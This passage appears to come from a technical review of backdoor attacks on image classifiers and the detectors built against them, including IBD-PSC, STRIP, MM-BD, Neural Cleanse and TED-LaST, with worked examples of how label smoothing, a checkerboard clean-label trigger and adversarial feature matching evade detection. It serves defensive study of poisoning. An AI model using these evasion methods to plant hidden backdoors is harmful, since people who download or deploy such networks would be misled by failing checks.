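STRIP works only if the trigger survives the blending. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.931 for BadNets but only 0.469 for WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. It was also below 0.5 for three other attacks.

### Amplifying the network instead of the image

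Hou and colleagues' own detector, IBD-PSC, leaves the image alone and changes the network. It uses the batch-normalisation layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer standardises each value a and then rescales it with two learned parameters, γ and β:

b = γ · (a − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

The detector works as follows:

1. Multiply γ and β by 1.5 in the last layer, then in the last two layers, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
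2. Make five versions of the network, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. Average the confidence that the five versions give to the label predicted by the original network.
4. Flag the image if this average is above 0.9.

Suppose the original network predicts labels for a clean image and a triggered one, each with a confidence of 0.99. If the five versions give the clean image's label 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is 0.47 and the detector accepts the image. If they give the triggered image's label 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the average is 0.97 and the detector flags the image.

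Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, amplifying them enough makes a backdoored network predict the target class for any image. Clean images from other classes then lose their original label, while triggered images keep theirs. Clean images from the target class should also keep their label, and so cause false alarms. With the WaNet attack, the detector flagged 69% of clean target-class images and 8% of other clean images. With BadNets, it flagged only 0.2% of clean target-class images, so the theorem does not fully describe what happens in practice.

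The detector still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.97 for all seven attacks on CIFAR-10. On networks without a backdoor, it flagged 2% to 3% of CIFAR-10 images and 6% to 7% of traffic signs.

### Letting the target class win narrowly

An attacker only needs the target class to score higher than the others, so its confidence does not have to be near 100%. Peng and colleagues therefore give a poisoned image the target label with a chosen probability and otherwise keep its true label.

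Take two classes, and suppose 60% of the triggered training images have the target label and 40% have the other one. If the network gives the target class a probability q on these images, its average loss is

−0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6 and a loss of 0.67. At q = 0.99 the loss would be 1.85, because the network would be confidently wrong on 40% of the images. Training therefore pushes the confidence towards 0.6, which is enough for the network to predict the target class. The entropy of this prediction is also 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, so STRIP has no low entropy to detect.

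Some images already resemble the target class and need less relabelling. If a clean network gives an image a probability α of belonging to the target class, and the attacker relabels it with probability p, the expected probability after poisoning is

α + (1 − α) · p

To reach 0.6, the attacker needs p = 0.6 when α is 0, but only p = 0.2 when α is 0.5. Peng and colleagues train a separate network on clean data to estimate α, so the attacker needs such data.

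A single trigger is not always reliable, so the attacker plants four, each in 1% of the training images, and can use several at once. With α = 0 and p = 0.6, the formula gives the target a probability of 0.60 with one trigger, 0.84 with two and 0.97 with all four. Using more triggers therefore makes the attack more reliable but also raises the model's confidence in the target.

With all four triggers, the smoothed attacks produced the target label for at least 94% of images, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of its level under ordinary attacks. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that STRIP missed when it flagged 1% of clean ones. SIG adds faint stripes to the image, and CelebA is a dataset of faces.

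| Dataset | BadNets, ordinary | BadNets, smoothed | SIG, ordinary | SIG, smoothed | WaNet, ordinary | WaNet, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Traffic signs | 0.2 | 98.9 | 82.5 | 100 | 68.0 | 100 |
| CelebA | 0.0 | 98.8 | 19.5 | 100 | 27.8 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP had already missed almost all the ordinary attacks, so smoothing made little difference. Many clean CIFAR-10 images also had low entropy, which forced the threshold down. These misses don't necessarily conflict with the AUROC of 0.931 that Hou and colleagues found for BadNets, because AUROC also averages over thresholds that allow far more false alarms.

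Peng and colleagues do not state how many triggers the images in this test carried. The number matters because with four triggers the formula predicts a confidence near the level STRIP was built to detect.

### Training a backdoor to evade IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC against two attackers who knew how it worked and could control the training as well as the data.

The first attacker trained the network to keep classifying clean images correctly after amplification, so that they would look as stable as triggered ones. This mostly failed, as the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 11 of 12 tests and fell to 0.819 in the other. The attacker had trained against one fixed choice of layers, but the detector chooses its layers anew for each network. It amplified 15 layers in the altered network, compared with 10 in an ordinary backdoored one, and some of those layers were not covered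 by the attack. An attacker who trained against many choices of layers would be a harder test.

The second attacker instead lowered the prediction confidence for triggered images. During training, the amplified network had to give them a probability of 0.8 for the target class and share the remaining 0.2 equally among the others. This reduced the network's accuracy on clean images. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 10.1% with BadNets and 46.3% with BATT (which uses a spatial transformation as its trigger), low enough that a defender would notice at once. It was 85.2% with WaNet, compared with 94.4% for an unpoisoned network.

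Their explanation is that a network can fit a label of 1 by relying on the trigger alone, but a softened label is harder to fit exactly, so the network also links ordinary image features to the target class and starts giving that label to clean images. The errors are consistent with this. With BadNets, 99.6% of the misclassified clean images got the target label, and an accuracy of 10.1% is about what a ten-class network would score by always giving the same answer.

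However, the loss in accuracy may be specific to this attack. Peng and colleagues also softened the labels, but their networks lost almost no accuracy. They gave the remaining probability to the image's true class, so training still favoured using the image's content. Hou and colleagues' attacker spread it over all the other classes in the amplified network. Hou and colleagues did not test the label-smoothed attack, so it is unclear whether IBD-PSC would detect it. Even in their own test, the WaNet version kept most of its accuracy and reduced the AUROC to 0.887.

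### A backdoor from 20 correctly labelled images

Attackers can also use a clean-label attack, which changes no labels. They add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Checkerboard*, using a pattern that makes pixels alternately slightly brighter and slightly darker.

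They derived the pattern from the same quantity as the Mahalanobis detectors. If Σ is the covariance of natural images, the trigger δ that stands out most from natural variation maximises

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

with every entry of δ between −1 and 1. The attacker does not know Σ, but neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. Yang and colleagues replace the expression with a weighted sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, plus the squares of the pixels themselves. No squared difference can exceed 4 and no square can exceed 1, and a checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere. The attacker therefore needs no training, no optimisation and no data to design the trigger.

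One attack on CIFAR-10 changed pixel values by at most 10/255 in 20 of the 50,000 training images. The poisoned network assigned the target label to 95.7% of triggered images from other classes, compared with 5.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. With only one poisoned image, the attack's success rate was still 74.4%.

IBD-PSC detected 2.7% of the triggered images at an FPR of 5.15%, so it flagged them less often than clean ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it detected 1.5% at an FPR of 1.98%. When the detector amplified the network, the confidence of triggered images fell much as it did for clean images, so they lacked the stable confidence that IBD-PSC uses to detect them.

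One possible reason is that a correctly labelled image contains other evidence for its label, so the network can rely less on the trigger. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues had detected two other clean-label attacks with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94. The small number of poisoned images or the faintness of the pattern may also matter. Yang and colleagues ran these tests on their own attack, so the result still needs independent confirmation. However, IBD-PSC failed even though they had not optimised the trigger to evade it.

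A defender who knows the pattern can weaken the attack. Subtracting the checkerboard component from each CIFAR-10 image cut the success rate to 50%, although doubling the trigger's strength raised it to 89%. Blurring the images worked better, cutting the success rate to below 1% while accuracy stayed at 93%. The attacker can respond with larger, two-by-two-pixel squares, which survive blurring. With 100 poisoned images, this version succeeded 71% of the time after the same blur, and almost always when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength.

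### Comparing the classes with each other

A defender can also test the network itself before using it, by computing one number for each class and checking for outliers. MM-BD, a detector from 2024, uses the largest margin by which a class's logit can exceed all the others. The defender finds this margin by searching over possible inputs, and needs no clean images. A strong backdoor should make this margin unusually large for its target class.

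To decide whether the largest of K margins, r, is abnormal, the defender fits a distribution to the other classes' margins. If F(r) is the probability that a draw from this distribution is below r, the p-value is

p = 1 − F(r)ᴷ

The p-value p is the chance that at least one of K ordinary classes would have a margin as large as r. An exponential distribution, F(r) = 1 − exp(−r/m), is a simple choice because its only parameter is the average margin m. Suppose there are ten classes, nine of them have an average margin of 5, and the tenth has a margin of 40. Then p is about 0.003, and the defender rejects the network. If the tenth margin is 15 instead, p is about 0.40, even when the other nine margins are so close together that the tenth stands out just as clearly. For ten classes, an exponential fit gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the largest margin is more than 5.3 times the average of the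 others. For 100 classes, the largest margin has to be more than 7.6 times that average.

Checkerboard produced no outlier. On CIFAR-10, the maximum margins of the ten classes lay between 4.73 and 5.96, and the target class's was 5.03. MM-BD gave a p-value of 0.99. A different distribution would not have helped, because the target's margin was not the largest.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign other images to that class. It flags a class if its patch is abnormally small compared with the others, usually when the anomaly index exceeds 2. In Peng and colleagues' tests, 7 of 12 ordinary backdoors exceeded this limit, but only 3 of 12 smoothed ones did, and all three were versions of BadNets. When the network assigns lower confidence to the target class, the search needs a larger patch to reach high confidence. Checkerboard's index was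 only 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on the ImageNet subset. Its trigger covers the whole image, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for small patches.

These tests are weaker evidence than they may seem because neither attack targeted the class statistics directly. An attacker who did might leave even fewer traces.

### Following an image through the layers

The feature-density detectors for altered inputs usually measure an image at one or a few layers. A backdoor detector can instead track how the image's neighbours change from layer to layer. If the target class is "cat", a picture of a dog containing the trigger starts out close to other dogs but has to end up close to cats. A picture of a real cat should be close to other cats in most layers.

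*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures this with ranks. At each layer, the detector sorts a set of clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class. The ranks for a real cat might be 3, 1, 1 and 1, while those for the triggered dog might be 40, 12, 3 and 1. Adding up the changes between layers gives 2 for the cat and 28 + 9 + 2 = 39 for the dog. Mo and colleagues found that triggered images usually have larger totals than clean images of the target class. The detector itself uses the whole list of ranks.

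An earlier version, TED, compared this list with those of clean images from all classes. That allowed too much variation, because a list that would be strange for a cat may be normal for a truck. TED-LaST makes two changes:

- It fits a separate outlier detector for each predicted class, and sets the threshold to reject 5% of that class's clean images.
- It gives more weight to layers where the predicted class forms a distinct cluster, since an unusual rank there is more informative.

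Mo and colleagues used 200 clean images per class on CIFAR-10 to test the detector against attackers who combine several ways of hiding a backdoor. These attackers may add the trigger to some training images but keep the correct labels, which stops the network from relying on the trigger alone. They may also use only part of the trigger in training and all of it later. Two established attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, do both. Mo and colleagues added a third method, in which the same trigger leads to different target classes depending on the image's original class and the trigger's strength.

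The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught, calculated from the precision and F1 scores in the paper.

| Attack | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 4 | 57 | 93 |
| Adap-Patch | 1 | 70 | 91 |
| All three methods combined | 7 | 67 | 85 |

TED-LaST resisted attacks that defeated STRIP almost completely, including one designed by Mo and colleagues. But these attacks hide the backdoor from detectors in general, and none was designed to lower TED-LaST's own score. Ranks are awkward to optimise because they change in jumps, but an attacker could replace them with the distance to the nearest target-class image, much as other attackers have replaced rounding with a smooth approximation.

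### Training the features to match

Attackers who control the training can go further than those who only supply data. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), Tan and Shokri trained the backdoored network together with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell poisoned images from clean ones by their internal features. The backdoored network learns to minimise

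(classification loss) − λ · (discriminator's loss)

The first term preserves the normal predictions and the backdoor. The second rewards the network for features that the discriminator cannot tell apart, and λ sets the weight of this reward. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so the attacker effectively trains against a detector that adapts. The method reportedly evaded defences that look for a separate cluster of poisoned examples in the features.

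If poisoning makes the features of triggered images at one layer follow the same distribution as those of clean images of the target class, no score computed from those features can separate the two groups. A threshold on such a score, whether the MSP or the Mahalanobis distance, rejects triggered images at the same rate as clean images of that class.

STRIP and TED-LaST may still work, because STRIP changes the image before it reaches that layer and TED-LaST also examines earlier layers. To evade TED-LaST as well, the attacker would have to match the features at many layers, as Kaya and colleagues did for batches of altered images. The earliest layers should be the hardest to match.

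This attacker needs far more access than one who slips 20 images into a dataset. But a defender who downloads a trained network from a third party gives the attacker that access, and Hou and colleagues designed IBD-PSC for this situation.
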